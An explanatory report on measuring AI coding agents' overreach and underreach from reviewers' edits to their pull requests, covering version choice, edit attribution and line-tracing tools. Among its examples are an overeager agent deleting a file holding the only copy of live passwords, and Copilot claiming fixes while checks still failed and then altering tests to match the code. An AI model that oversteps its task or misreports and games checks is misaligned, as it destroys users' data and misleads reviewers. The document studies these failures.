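# Reviewer deletions and additions in AI-written code as signs of overreach and underreach

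## What reviewer edits are thought to reveal

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out written requests in a software project by reading and editing files and running commands. Someone usually reviews the agent's code before the project accepts it. Reviewers often delete some of the agent's lines, add their own, and accept the rest. These edits show, line by line, where a human thought the code needed changing.

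On a simple reading of reviewers' edits, the agent probably did more than the request called for where reviewers deleted its code, and less where they added code. Gathering this evidence takes no extra effort from reviewers, who produce it in their ordinary work. How reliable it is depends on how projects store, compare and edit code.

### From request to merged code

On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, a request often starts as an issue, an entry in the project's tracker that describes a bug or a desired change. According to GitHub, a user who assigns an issue to Copilot, the company's agent, can add instructions, for example about tests, code style or files to leave alone. Copilot receives the issue's title and description, the comments posted so far, the user's instructions and any standing instructions the project keeps for it. It does not see comments added to the issue later,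 so anyone who wants something different after that must say so in the pull request.

The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the project's history where its changes don't affect the main code. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, Copilot creates the branch, then opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, adds commits (saved sets of changes) as it works, and asks for a review when it finishes.

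A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others can review, edit, merge or close. Merging it brings the changes into another branch, normally the project's main one. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, people first discuss the changes line by line, automated checks run the tests, and the author updates the proposal in response. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that the members of a team that shares one repository can all write to it, and that an outside contributor can let the project's maintainers change the contributor's branch. A reviewer who dislikes a line in an agent's pull request can therefore ask the agent to fix it or edit the line directly.

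Reviewers work from a diff, which lists the lines removed and added between two versions of a file. Suppose a project has a function, `fetch`, that downloads the text of a web page, and someone asks an agent to give `fetch` a ten-second timeout and make it reject an empty address. The agent returns the following change.

```diff
@@ -1,3 +1,4 @@
 def fetch(url):
-    reply = get(url)
+    reply = get(url, timeout=10)
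+    log(url)
     return reply.text
```

The top line shows that three lines of the old file, starting at line 1, have become four lines in the new one. A minus sign marks a line that the agent removed, and a plus sign marks a line that it added. Lines that begin with a space are unchanged. The three marked lines form a hunk, a contiguous block of changed lines. The term comes from the manual of the GNU project, which makes a widely used `diff` program.

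The diff format has no marker for an altered line. In the second line of the function, the agent only inserted `timeout=10`, but the diff shows the old line as removed and the new line as added. Any method that counts deletions and additions in a diff will therefore count this edit as one of each.

### Overreach and underreach

The agent in the example made two mistakes. It added `log(url)`, which writes each address to a log, though logging was not part of the request. This is overreach, which means changing something the request did not call for. The agent also failed to reject empty addresses. This is underreach, which means not doing something the request called for. Both can occur in the same pull request, even in the same function, as they did here.

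*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an issue in astropy, a Python library for astronomy, that called for one new argument, `header_rows`, in the code that writes tables in a plain-text format. One system's patch added the argument, but it also deleted an existing variable and added a new `read()` method, neither of which the issue required. The excess arose because a reviewing agent had asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. Overreach can therefore include deleting code as well as adding it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives an example of underreach in which a user wants a list of specific model identifiers and the model lists only the names of product families.

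Both definitions measure the agent's work against the request, so whether the same code counts as overreach or underreach depends on what the user asked for. A bare request for an analytics dashboard calls for less than a request for a dashboard with as many relevant features as possible. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* uses nearly this pair of prompts to advise users to say so when they want more than the task strictly requires. The guide also warns that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if the user wanted the changes made. Whether the model fell short in that case depends on whether its work is judged by what the user said or what the user wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions from intentions and defines overreach as taking "actions beyond the stated scope".

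*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the limits of the task. In its example, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a directory of five files. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the live passwords.

A request also covers any unstated changes needed to carry it out. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) observes that an agent may find it cannot complete the requested change without touching something outside the boundary it received. If the `get` function in the example did not accept a timeout, the agent would have to edit `get` too, and that edit would not be overreach even though nobody had mentioned `get`.

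Over-editing, a related term, is judged by what is necessary rather than by what the user requested. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) applies it to rewriting code beyond what a bug fix requires, and *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) applies it to the tendency to change more than necessary. The two standards usually give the same result, but they can differ. If a user asks for a bug fix and a page of documentation, an agent that leaves out the documentation has underreached, even though the fix works without it.

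### The directional reading

The hypothesis is that a reviewer's deletions from an agent's work suggest overreach and that additions suggest underreach. This report calls it directional because it links the two kinds of edit to opposite errors. Suppose the reviewer of `fetch` deletes the logging line and adds a two-line check for empty addresses. Under the hypothesis, the deletion suggests that the agent did too much and the addition suggests that it did too little, and both inferences are correct in this case.

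A deletion suggests overreach only if reviewers delete agent lines more often when those lines exceed the request than when they do not. Even when the difference is large, most deleted lines can still be within the request. In an invented example, 10 of 100 agent lines go beyond the request, and reviewers delete 60% of those 10 and 10% of the other 90. They delete 6 lines that overreach and 9 that do not, so overreach makes up 40% of the deleted lines, compared with 10% of all agent lines. The same arithmetic applies to additions and underreach.

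Reading reviewer edits this way offers information that the usual measures miss. The merge rate, which is the share of finished pull requests that a project accepted, counts the `fetch` change as a full success, the same as a change that nobody needed to edit. A rejection doesn't show whether the agent did too much or too little, or whether it erred at all. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated work, changes superseded by newer ones, and inactivity among the reasons for closing an agent's pull request.

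The total number of changed lines gives more detail than the merge rate, but it also doesn't show whether the agent did too much or too little. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how heavily people revised a pull request partly by the sum of the lines they added and deleted after the first commit. For `fetch`, the sum is three. It would also be three if the reviewer had only deleted three lines of unwanted logging, or had only added three missing lines. Someone trying to improve the agent would want it to do less in the first case and more in the second, but couldn't tell from the sum which case applied.

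The size of the agent's own patch is a similarly flawed measure. Goel and colleagues argue that one cannot tell from size alone whether the extra edits were needed, or even what they were. A long patch may, for example, contain many tests that the user was glad to have.

Edits can also reveal corrections that people never put into words. Tang and colleagues study logs of conversations between developers and agents, and they deliberately exclude cases in which a developer silently rejects the output or edits the code directly. They expect the logs to miss small coding errors more often than overreach, because developers tend to complain about overreach but are more likely to fix small errors themselves without comment. The code's history keeps corrections made after the agent submits its pull request, but those a developer makes earlier, in their own editor, may appear in neither the history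 nor the logs.

Additions can show what an agent left out. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request in which the agent wrote support for a type of graphics hardware but no tests for it, and a later commit added a full set. Under the directional reading, those tests would be a sign of underreach. That conclusion is fair if the request or the project's standing rules called for tests, but doubtful if the reviewer simply likes them.

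### What the method compares

Applying the reading requires three versions of the code. The base version is the code before the agent changed it, the agent version is the code the agent submitted for review, and the merged version is the code the project accepted. They differ as follows in the running example.

| Code | Base version | Agent version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reply = get(url)` | present | absent | absent |
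| `reply = get(url, timeout=10)` | absent | present | present |
| `log(url)` | absent | present | absent |
| Check for an empty address (two lines) | absent | absent | present |

The base, agent and merged versions are all needed. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, a pull request compares the branch that holds the changes with the base branch. Once the reviewer has finished, that comparison runs from the base version to the merged version. It doesn't show `log(url)`, the one clear piece of overreach in the example, because the agent added that line and the reviewer deleted it. The line is still in the agent version, which one can recover from the branch's commit history.

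Comparing only the agent version with the merged version recovers `log(url)`, but it doesn't show whether a deleted line was the agent's own or had been in the project for years. Only the base version can show that, and it matters because a reviewer who deletes old code is not removing the agent's work. The base version is also needed to interpret additions, because when a reviewer restores a line that the agent removed, the edit adds code but points to overreach.

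### What has to hold

Even when all three versions are available, a reviewer's deletions and additions are signs of overreach and underreach only if the attribution is correct, the method recognises moves and rewrites, and the reviewer's reason for the change concerns the scope of the request.

Both people and agents can commit to one branch, so crediting every change after the first submission to a human would mistake an agent's revisions for a reviewer's judgment. Peralta and colleagues separate merges in which the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback from merges in which reviewers committed changes themselves. A line may disappear before the merge in either case, but only in the second did a human make the edit. To find the share of revisions that agents helped with, Watanabe and colleagues searched the later commits for a note naming Claude as co-author.

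Moves and rewrites show up as deletions and additions because a diff program only matches lines. The GNU manual gives the example of a file with the three lines a, b and c, and a second file with the same lines in reverse order. The program reports two deletions and two additions, and which lines it reports depends on which one it treats as common to both files. Similarly, if the reviewer of `fetch` renamed `reply` to `response`, two lines would each show up once as deleted and once as added. In a naive count, this edit would register as both overreach and underreach, even though it did not change the function's behaviour.

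The reason for an edit is the hardest of the three to establish. A project's history can often show who made an edit, and a careful comparison can show that a block of code only moved, but the history records the editor's reason only if somebody wrote it down. The reviewer may have deleted `log(url)` because nobody had asked for logging. Or the addresses may contain passwords, in which case the reviewer might have deleted the line even if the request had called for a log, and the diff would be identical. Some edits are also hard to classify as a matter of either scope or quality. Watanabe and colleagues mention a reviewer who removed unused imports, lines that load code the program never uses. No one had asked for those lines, but it is a stretch to say that the agent took on a larger task than it should have.

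## Choosing the versions to compare and identifying the editor

An agent's branch usually goes through several states before the merge, and a researcher has to pick one as the agent's version. An early state mixes the agent's own corrections with the reviewer's, while a late one leaves out changes that the reviewer asked for. The researcher then has to work out who decided on each later edit, since the person who decided on it did not always type it.

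### Where to start counting

Suppose the change to `fetch` reached the project in four commits:

1. The agent adds two debugging lines, `print(url)` and `print(reply)`, to see what the function does.
2. The agent deletes those lines, adds the timeout and `log(url)`, and requests a review.
3. The reviewer tells the agent to remove the logging, and the agent deletes `log(url)`.
4. The reviewer adds the two-line check for empty addresses by hand.

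The merged version is the same as before, but the number of edits depends on which state serves as the agent version.

| Agent version | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| First commit | 3 | 3 |
| State at the review request | 1 | 2 |
| Last agent commit before a human commit | 0 | 2 |

Counting from the first commit gives the worst result. The debugging lines look like overreach and the timeout looks like something the agent forgot, although the agent had dealt with both before anyone reviewed the code. The logging line, the only real overreach here, doesn't show up because it is in neither the first commit nor the merged version.

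Counting from the last agent commit before a human commit also misses the deletion of the logging line, which the agent had already made at the reviewer's request. If the reviewer had added the check first and asked for the deletion afterwards, this rule would have picked the second commit and found one deletion and two additions. The reviewer wanted the same changes in both cases, so the count shouldn't depend on their order.

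The right version to compare is the code as it stood when review was requested, and it is fairly easy to find. According to GitHub's *Issue event types*, a pull request's timeline has separate entries for a draft becoming ready for review, a review request and each submitted review. The entry for a submitted review includes the identifier of the latest commit at that moment, which helps because commit entries have no field for when the commits reached GitHub.

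If a person fixes a line while the pull request is still a draft, the agent version will include that fix if it is taken at the review request. When a person has edited the code or instructed the agent before that point, it is better to start from the state just before they first did so.

### Agents that commit several times

Watanabe and colleagues used the first commit as the baseline. They treated the 261 of 475 merged pull requests that had a single commit as unrevised, and measured revisions to the other 214 from the second commit onward. This works if the agent finishes its task in one commit, but Copilot adds commits as it works, so the same rule would count its ordinary progress as revision.

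The number of commits in a pull request varies by agent. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, studied 6,774 merged pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. The median number of commits was four for Copilot, three for Devin and one for OpenAI's Codex. Even if reviewers treated all three agents identically, counting changes from the second commit onward as revisions would make Copilot look the most heavily revised.

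Takerngsaksiri and colleagues excluded Codex, whose commits are hard to recognise, and found that agents had made every commit in 54.1% of the remaining pull requests. Some of these pull requests had only one commit, so the figure doesn't show how often the rule gives a wrong result. But under the rule, any with four commits would count as having three revisions, even though no human made them.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, used a narrower rule, counting a pull request as modified only if a developer added a commit after the agent's initial submission. This excludes the agent's own corrections, but it also excludes changes that a reviewer requested and the agent made, such as the third commit in the example.

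Adding up the changes commit by commit also overcounts, because it includes lines that were added and later removed. In the example, the second through fourth commits contain four deletions and four additions, including one of each for `log(url)`. A direct comparison of the first commit with the merged version gives three of each. Comparing two versions directly is therefore the better way to count changed lines, and the commits in between are useful mainly for finding out who changed each line.

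### How merges and rewritten histories hide edits

Projects often rewrite their history, which can remove the evidence of a reviewer's edits. GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains that an ordinary merge keeps every commit from the branch, while a squash merge combines them into one. After a squash merge, the main branch shows only the change from the base version to the merged version, without `log(url)` or any sign of which lines the reviewer wrote.

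A rebase merge keeps the commits separate but recreates them with new identifiers. Git records both an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. GitHub updates the committer in every rebase merge, so researchers should use the author to identify who made an edit.

Squashing loses less information if the researcher collects the commits from the pull request instead of the main branch. According to GitHub's reference, its query interface lists the commits on each pull request's branch that are not on the base branch. It also has a field for the last commit on the branch, which remains available after someone deletes the branch. The researcher can't match the squashed commit to the originals by identifier, though, because GitHub notes that squashing loses the original identifiers. Squashing can also cause a pull request to list commits that the project has already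 accepted, if an agent keeps working on the same branch after an earlier squash merge.

A force-push replaces the commits on a branch with different ones, which can hide an edit even from the pull request's own commit list. A reviewer could fold the check for empty addresses into the agent's second commit and push the result, and Git would still list the agent as that commit's author. If the whole branch were combined into one commit, the single-commit test would class the pull request as unrevised.

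Some of the history that a force-push overwrites can be recovered. GitHub's *Force push timeline event* (2018) describes the addition of force-pushes to the timeline, with a link that compares the commits before and after. The query interface also gives the account that pushed and both commits, although either commit can be missing. Every review comment on the code includes the hunk it refers to, so the lines that a reviewer discussed may survive even when the commit does not.

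Other people's work can also enter the comparison. While a pull request waits for review, the main branch changes, and someone may update the agent's branch by merging the main branch into it or by rebasing, which re-creates the branch's commits on top of the newest code. Suppose a colleague has meanwhile added 40 lines to the file that contains `fetch`. A direct comparison of the agent version with the merged version would show 40 extra additions, which would count as a sign of underreach under the directional reading. GitHub's force-push link has the same flaw after a rebase because it compares the two commits directly.

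Applying the agent's change to the updated main branch before comparing it with the merged version keeps the colleague's lines from showing up as differences, because both versions then contain them. If the agent's and the colleague's changes conflict, someone has to decide how to combine them, and the resulting edits are weak evidence of whether the agent kept to the request.

### Reading the marks on a commit

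Before looking for human edits, a researcher has to find pull requests that agents worked on. The account that opened a pull request doesn't reliably show this, because pull requests from Claude Code and Codex, and most of those from Cursor, come from the developer's own account (*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 2026). Searching by account can also put agents' work in a sample of human work, because since June 2026 a search for a user's pull requests has included those that Copilot opened on the user's behalf (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026).

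*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) looks for agents in two steps. It first checks the branch name, the labels and the author of the pull request, and if nothing matches, it checks the authors and co-authors of the commits. It ignores assignees, because a developer may assign Copilot to a pull request only to review it. By this method, 115,771 of 336,041 merged pull requests in Java projects had support from an agent. Since one matching commit is enough, a human may have written most of the code in some of them. If the agent contributed only the last of four commits, the pull request has no agent version that a reviewer later responded to.

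Agents also sign individual commits in different ways. The table combines GitHub's description of Copilot with the patterns that Cynthia et al. and Takerngsaksiri et al. used.

| Agent | Usual author of its commits | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Copilot | The person who gave the task, as co-author |
| Claude Code | The developer | Claude, as co-author |
| Cursor | Cursor Agent | An account named `cursoragent` |
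| Devin | Devin's bot account | A link to the Devin run |
| Codex | The developer | Usually none |

A co-author trailer is a line at the end of a commit message that names another contributor. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that Copilot is the author of its commits and the human who set the task is the co-author. Claude Code reverses these roles, with the human as author and Claude as co-author. A researcher who treated every commit with a human co-author as a human edit would misclassify large numbers of Copilot's commits.

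Both studies classify a commit as human if it has no recognisable mark, so missing marks make people appear to edit more than they do. The problem is worst for Codex. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a mark on fewer than 2% of Codex's commits and left Codex out of their analysis of who wrote each commit. Cynthia and colleagues kept Codex in, relying on a "Codex" label that appears in the record before the commit. If the label is missing, they credit the commit to the developer.

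Automatic tools should have a separate group. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues use one for every remaining account whose name ends in "[bot]", including tools that update dependencies or fix formatting. But a developer can also run such a tool and commit the result from their own account. Cynthia and colleagues describe a change by Copilot that failed a check by Prettier, a program that enforces a standard code layout. The developer corrected the formatting in a follow-up commit and cleaned up Copilot's tests. Only the clean-up reflects a judgment about the agent's work, because the formatting follows Prettier's rules, so it is safer to classify hunks than whole commits.

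When a reviewer suggests an edit by writing replacement lines in a comment, someone else may accept and commit them. The comment is then better evidence of who chose the edit than the commit's author is. If a reviewing agent made the suggestion, the person who accepted it agreed with the edit but might never have thought of making it.

### When the reviewer decides and the agent types

In the example, the reviewer asked the agent to delete `log(url)` and added the check for empty addresses by hand. Both edits reflect the reviewer's judgment of the agent's work, even though the agent made the deletion.

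Leaving out delegated edits, which reviewers ask the agent to make, would make an agent look faultless in a team that always sent its work back for correction. It could also undercount underreach relative to overreach if reviewers tended to delete lines themselves but ask the agent for additions.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, measured how often people give agents such commands during review. They compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by humans from the same AIDev projects, each of which had at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). They had already removed 1,044 pull requests from the human group because they found that bots or AI agents had created them.

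A program then sorted the human comments by fixed text patterns. It classed comments as steering if they combined the name of an AI tool with a verb such as "fix", "run" or "update". It put commands to other automatic systems in a second group and everything else in a third, from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers checked 800 comments by hand, and their labels matched the program's on 96.5% of them.

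On agents' pull requests, 1,647 of 6,354 human comments (25.92%) were steering commands, meaning commands addressed to an AI tool. On human pull requests, 72 of 4,412 comments (1.63%) were. Some of this gap is expected because a human's pull request usually has no coding agent to instruct, so the share on agents' pull requests is more useful than the gap.

The 25.92% is a share of comments, and one comment can lead to many edits or none, so it doesn't show what share of their edits reviewers delegated. It is also an uncertain estimate of the share of comments that asked an agent for an edit. It could be too high because the patterns also match commands to reviewing tools such as CodeRabbit, and a request to run a review changes no code. It could be too low because a comment such as "please drop this line" names no tool and would fall into the third group, even if the agent acted on it.

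It has become easier to connect a Copilot edit to the instruction that prompted it. Since August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot has responded only when someone with write access mentions it by name in a comment. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* adds that the timeline shows when Copilot started work. A researcher can find the comment and the session that followed, then compare the code before and after that session. This is harder with older data, such as the agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, which end in July 2025, just before the change.

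The wording of a reviewer's request affects how much of the resulting edit was the reviewer's decision. A reviewer who writes "Delete the logging line" has decided what should go, and the agent only carries it out. Cynthia and colleagues describe a vaguer exchange, in which a developer had asked Copilot to migrate a set of user-interface tests. The developer told Copilot that the automated checks had failed, and Copilot replied that it had fixed the problem, but the checks failed again. After a little guidance, two more attempts and another complaint, Copilot changed the tests to match how the component behaved. The developer had decided that the work wasn't finished, but Copilot chose which lines to change. If it deleted lines along the way, nobody had judged them to be outside the request.

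An agent can also do more than the reviewer asked. If the reviewer tells it to delete `log(url)` and it renames `reply` in the same commit, only the deletion is the reviewer's decision. The renaming is new agent work and may itself be overreach. Some instructions come from reviewing agents rather than people. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, agents wrote 72.47% of all review comments on agents' pull requests. When a coding agent revises its work after such a comment, the revision may not reflect any human's opinion.

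### Rules for sorting the edits

A researcher could apply the following rules:

1. Use the state at the first review request as the agent version, or the state just before a person first stepped in if that was earlier. Use the last commit on the branch at the time of the merge as the merged version.
2. Apply the agent's change to the updated main branch before comparing, and set aside edits that only resolve a conflict. If a force-push has removed the agent version and the timeline can't supply it, exclude the pull request.
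3. Count an edit as a human decision if a person made it by hand, wrote it as a suggestion that someone accepted, or told the agent specifically to make it. Record direct and delegated edits separately.
4. Count an edit as agent self-correction if the agent made it unprompted, or in response to a failed check, a general complaint or another agent's comment. Treat anything in a delegated commit that goes beyond the instruction as new agent work.
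5. Count formatting, dependency updates and similar changes as the work of automatic tools, even if a person committed them.
6. Keep unmarked commits separate if the agent rarely signs its work, and report the results with and without them.

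## Tracing each line to its origin

Once a researcher has chosen which versions to compare, every changed line still needs a line origin, a record of whether it came from the base version, the agent or a human editor. An ordinary diff doesn't contain that information. Suppose `fetch` had always included the comment `# TODO: retry`, and the reviewer deleted it together with `log(url)`. Leaving out the check for empty addresses, the diff from the agent version to the merged version would look like this:

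```diff
 def fetch(url):
-    # TODO: retry
     reply = get(url, timeout=10)
-    log(url)
     return reply.text
```

Both deleted lines have a minus sign, but only `log(url)` was the agent's work.

### Comparing three versions

A line that appears in at least one of the three versions can follow seven patterns. The table assumes that humans made every edit after the agent version.

| Base | Agent | Merged | What happened | Diff from agent to merged version |
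|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | Nobody changed the line | Unchanged |
| present | present | absent | A human deleted old code | Deletion |
| present | absent | present | The agent removed old code and a human restored it | Addition |
| present | absent | absent | The agent removed old code and nobody restored it | Not shown |
| absent | present | present | A human kept the agent's line | Unchanged |
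| absent | present | absent | A human deleted the agent's line | Deletion |
| absent | absent | present | A human added a new line | Addition |

In the last column, a deletion has two possible explanations and so does an addition.

Two diffs are enough to tell these cases apart. The diff from the base version to the agent version shows which lines of the agent version are old and which the agent added. The diff from the agent version to the merged version shows which of those lines the reviewer deleted. To find restorations, the researcher must also list the old lines that the agent removed and check the reviewer's additions against that list.

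A diff traces lines more reliably than searching each version for a line's text, which is simpler but can miss deletions when the same text occurs more than once in a file. If the agent adds a second `return None` and the reviewer deletes it, all three versions still contain `return None`, so the search finds no deletion. A diff matches lines in order, so it would show that one copy was deleted, though it might pick the wrong copy if the two were close together.

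A tool can have all three versions and still leave the deleted lines unlabeled. whogitit's *Core Concepts* describes a tool that saves a file before the agent's edits, after each edit and at the commit, then labels lines as AI, AI modified by a human, human, original or unknown. But according to the comments in its source code, whogitit labels only the lines in the final content. It would label the timeout correctly but give the deleted `log(url)` no label.

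### Replaying an agent's session

Agents often write code and then replace it before anyone sees it, and a comparison of three versions misses this. The transcript of a session, which logs each prompt, reply and tool call, can fill the gap. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as editing a file or running a command. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their transcripts, and traced the agents' lines by replaying the sessions:

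1. Start from the parent commit, the last one before the work in question, and tag every line as base.
2. Apply the agent's first tool call that changed a file.
3. Compare the file before and after the call with `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool that pairs up matching runs of lines. Lines that match keep their tags, and new lines get the tag agent.
4. Repeat this for every later call that changed a file, in chronological order. If the agent replaces a line that it wrote earlier, count the old line as a self-overwrite.
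5. Compare the result with the committed file. An agent line that is still there has survived. Count the others as human overwrites if a person changed them and as human deletions if a person dropped them.

The replay ends at a commit rather than a merged pull request, so it can capture corrections that developers make in their own editor before they submit anything.

Baumann and colleagues derive two rates from the counts:

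- Coding efficiency = agent lines that survived ÷ all lines the agent produced × 100
- Code survival rate = agent lines that survived ÷ agent lines in the agent's final state × 100

To see how they differ, suppose a developer works on `fetch` with an agent. The agent's first tool call adds two debugging lines. Its second deletes them and adds the timeout and `log(url)`. The developer then deletes `log(url)` by hand, writes the two-line check for empty addresses and commits.

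| Point in the session | Lines in the file | Agent lines produced so far | Agent lines in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent commit | 3 base | 0 | 0 |
| After the first tool call | 3 base, 2 agent | 2 | 2 |
| After the second tool call | 2 base, 2 agent | 4 | 2 |
| Commit | 2 base, 1 agent, 2 human | 4 | 1 |

The agent wrote four lines, two remained when it finished, and one reached the commit. Coding efficiency is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, and the code survival rate is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The survival rate suits the directional reading better because it excludes the debugging lines that the agent removed itself.

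But the survival rate also doesn't count deletions that the developer delegates to the agent. If the developer had told the agent to remove `log(url)`, the agent's final state would contain only the timeout line, and the survival rate would be 100% even though the developer had rejected a line. Coding efficiency would still be 25%, but the rejected line and the debugging lines would both count as self-overwrites. Delegated deletions are probably common, since Baumann and colleagues note that self-overwrites typically happen when a user objects and tells the agent to redo something. Distinguishing rejected lines from debugging lines requires reading the prompt before each self-overwrite, which is in the transcript.

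Neither rate changes when a human adds code. Both would be the same if the developer had left out the check for empty addresses or written fifty more lines. To cover underreach, a researcher would have to extend the replay to count the committed lines that match nothing in the agent's final state. The replay would also have to keep the base lines that the agent removed, so that the researcher could recognise any that the developer restored.

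Most of the code labeled "deleted" does seem to have been left out of the commit. When the researchers checked 100 deletions of agent code by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form. Four reappeared with few changes, and the other four had some similarity to the committed code. These figures don't confirm that a human removed the code.

The replay also needs a clear link between a session and a commit, but a session can lead to several commits or share one with other sessions. Baumann and colleagues could attribute lines unambiguously in 47.7% of sessions and restricted these measures to those sessions. The logs are stored only when someone commits, so the dataset may be missing sessions in which the user threw out all of the agent's work, including cases of severe overreach.

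### Recording authorship as the code is written

Some tools record who wrote each line as it is written. Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that now belongs to OpenAI. Entire makes the command-line tool that produced the transcripts in *SWE-chat*. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format that any such tool could use. The older alternative, `git blame`, lists the commit that last changed each line of a file.

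| Method | What it stores | Finest detail about a line | Deleted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git AI | A note attached to each commit | The session, message and tool call that produced it | Not listed in the note, but a separate command can label them |
| Entire | Transcripts and totals on a separate branch | The commit that introduced it | Not listed, but a researcher can replay the transcript |
| Agent Trace | Ranges of lines, in a place the implementer chooses | The conversation and the type of contributor | The format has no position for them |
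| `git blame` | Nothing beyond Git's own history | The commit that last changed it | Available only in an older version that contains them |

Git AI relies on hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. According to its version 1.0 announcement, one hook runs just before the agent edits a file and marks everything changed since the previous checkpoint as human work. Another runs after the edit and marks the new changes as the agent's. When the developer commits, the tool merges the checkpoints into a log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which holds extra data without altering the commit. For the agent's version of `fetch`, the note would assign lines 2 and 3, the timeout and `log(url)`, to the agent's session. According to Git AI, newer notes also identify the message that led to each range of lines, because a single session can produce 10,000 lines.

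Git AI used to record deletions more fully. In version 1.0, the log listed the lines each prompt had added, marked with a plus sign, and those it had removed, marked with a minus sign. The notes in the current documentation list only the positions of lines that exist in the commit. So does format 3.0.0, as shown in the file *gitai.rs* from tracevault, another program that reads these notes.

The summary statistics have changed in the same way. An older Git AI README, preserved in a copy of the project, lists fields for the total lines deleted by AI and for "mixed" additions. According to Git AI's *Commit Stats*, the tool now divides added lines into human, AI and unknown, but reports deleted lines only as a raw count from Git, with no author. The field `ai_accepted` should count the AI lines that people committed without editing, but it currently always equals the total of AI additions, so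 using it to measure how often reviewers leave agent code alone would always give 100%.

Git AI's *CLI Reference* describes one command, `git ai diff`, that recovers the information needed for the directional reading. It compares any two commits and labels each deleted line with whoever wrote it in the older commit. A comparison of the agent version with the merged version would mark `log(url)` as the agent's line and `# TODO: retry` as a human's, if somebody had recorded the comment's author. The label doesn't show who deleted the line, so the researcher still has to apply the rules for identifying the editor. The command also can't find a line that a developer deleted before the first commit. The record for each prompt has totals for deletions and overridden lines, but no line numbers.

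Entire keeps more of the session but less detail about each line. According to Scarlett (2026), the tool stores temporary checkpoints outside the working branch while the agent works, and writes a permanent one when the developer commits. The commit message includes a trailer with the checkpoint's identifier, which links to the transcript, prompts and attribution totals.

*How Entire Works Under the Hood*, for which Danjou had Claude Code explain the tool's source code, describes how Entire arrives at those totals. Each time the developer submits a prompt, before the agent starts, the tool compares the files with the last checkpoint and treats any difference as human work. At the commit, it stores the number of agent lines, human-added lines and human-modified lines, along with the agent's percentage. When a developer adds lines to a file and then removes some, the tool assumes they removed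 their own lines first.

That assumption can make the tool undercount overreach. If a developer added the two-line check to `fetch` and then deleted `log(url)`, the tool would treat the deleted line as one of the developer's own. It would subtract one line from the total for human additions and would not count the deletion as a removal of the agent's code. The stored transcript is therefore more useful than the stored totals. Baumann and colleagues replayed the sessions for a related reason, since Entire's percentage doesn't show which tool call produced each line or whether the agent overwrote its own code.

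Agent Trace has four types of contributor: human, AI, mixed and unknown. The mixed type covers both AI output that a human edited and human code that an AI edited. Because the label doesn't show who corrected whom, it can't serve alone as evidence of overreach or underreach. The specification defines a contribution as an addition, a modification or a deletion, but each record consists of ranges of line numbers in a particular revision of the file, where a deleted line has no position. A tool could put deletions in the free-form metadata field, though other tools wouldn't be built to read them there.

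These designs were all built to identify who wrote the code a project now contains, and they suit that purpose. Deleted lines aren't part of that code, so omitting them doesn't affect the answer. For the directional reading, however, omitting them removes the evidence of overreach.

### Reconstructing authorship with git blame

Most public pull requests have no notes or transcripts, so `git blame` may be the only option for them. It needs no preparation because it uses data Git already stores. The merged version doesn't contain the lines that the reviewer deleted, such as `log(url)`, so tracing them requires running `git blame` on the agent version. There it would show that `log(url)` came from the agent's second commit and that the old comment came from a much earlier one.

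Tracing a line to the commit that introduced it gives the right origin only if each commit has a single author. If a developer fixes a line by hand before committing the agent's work, the developer's line and the agent's lines trace to the same commit. Entire warns of this problem with its experimental `entire blame` command, which follows `git blame` and labels each line as AI, human or mixed according to the commit that introduced it. A line that someone edited by hand inside an AI commit still gets the AI label. A rebase, a squash or a manually resolved conflict can also change which commit Git credits for the line.

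Git AI and Agent Trace also use blame. To look up a line in Agent Trace, you find the commit that last changed it, open the record for that commit and search for a range that includes the line. The extra record makes the result more precise than blame alone, but if blame identifies the wrong commit, the lookup fails or returns the wrong author.

### Why Entire stops short of durable line attribution

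Entire doesn't promise to track every line's author permanently, for reasons given in its documentation. Lines shift, split, merge with nearby edits and get rewritten. Developers rebase, amend, cherry-pick and squash commits, resolve conflicts by hand, merge through a website and mix their own edits into a commit before making it. To keep every line's author correct, repair software would have to run everywhere that history changes. Entire instead preserves the transcript and the link between commit and session, which it considers more durable.

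It also prefers commit trailers to Git notes. An ordinary push leaves notes behind unless someone configures it otherwise, and a note is attached to a commit identifier, which changes in a rebase. A trailer is part of the commit message, so it stays with the message through both. But Danjou points out that when a project squashes five commits into one, their trailers disappear and the merged commit loses its link to the sessions.

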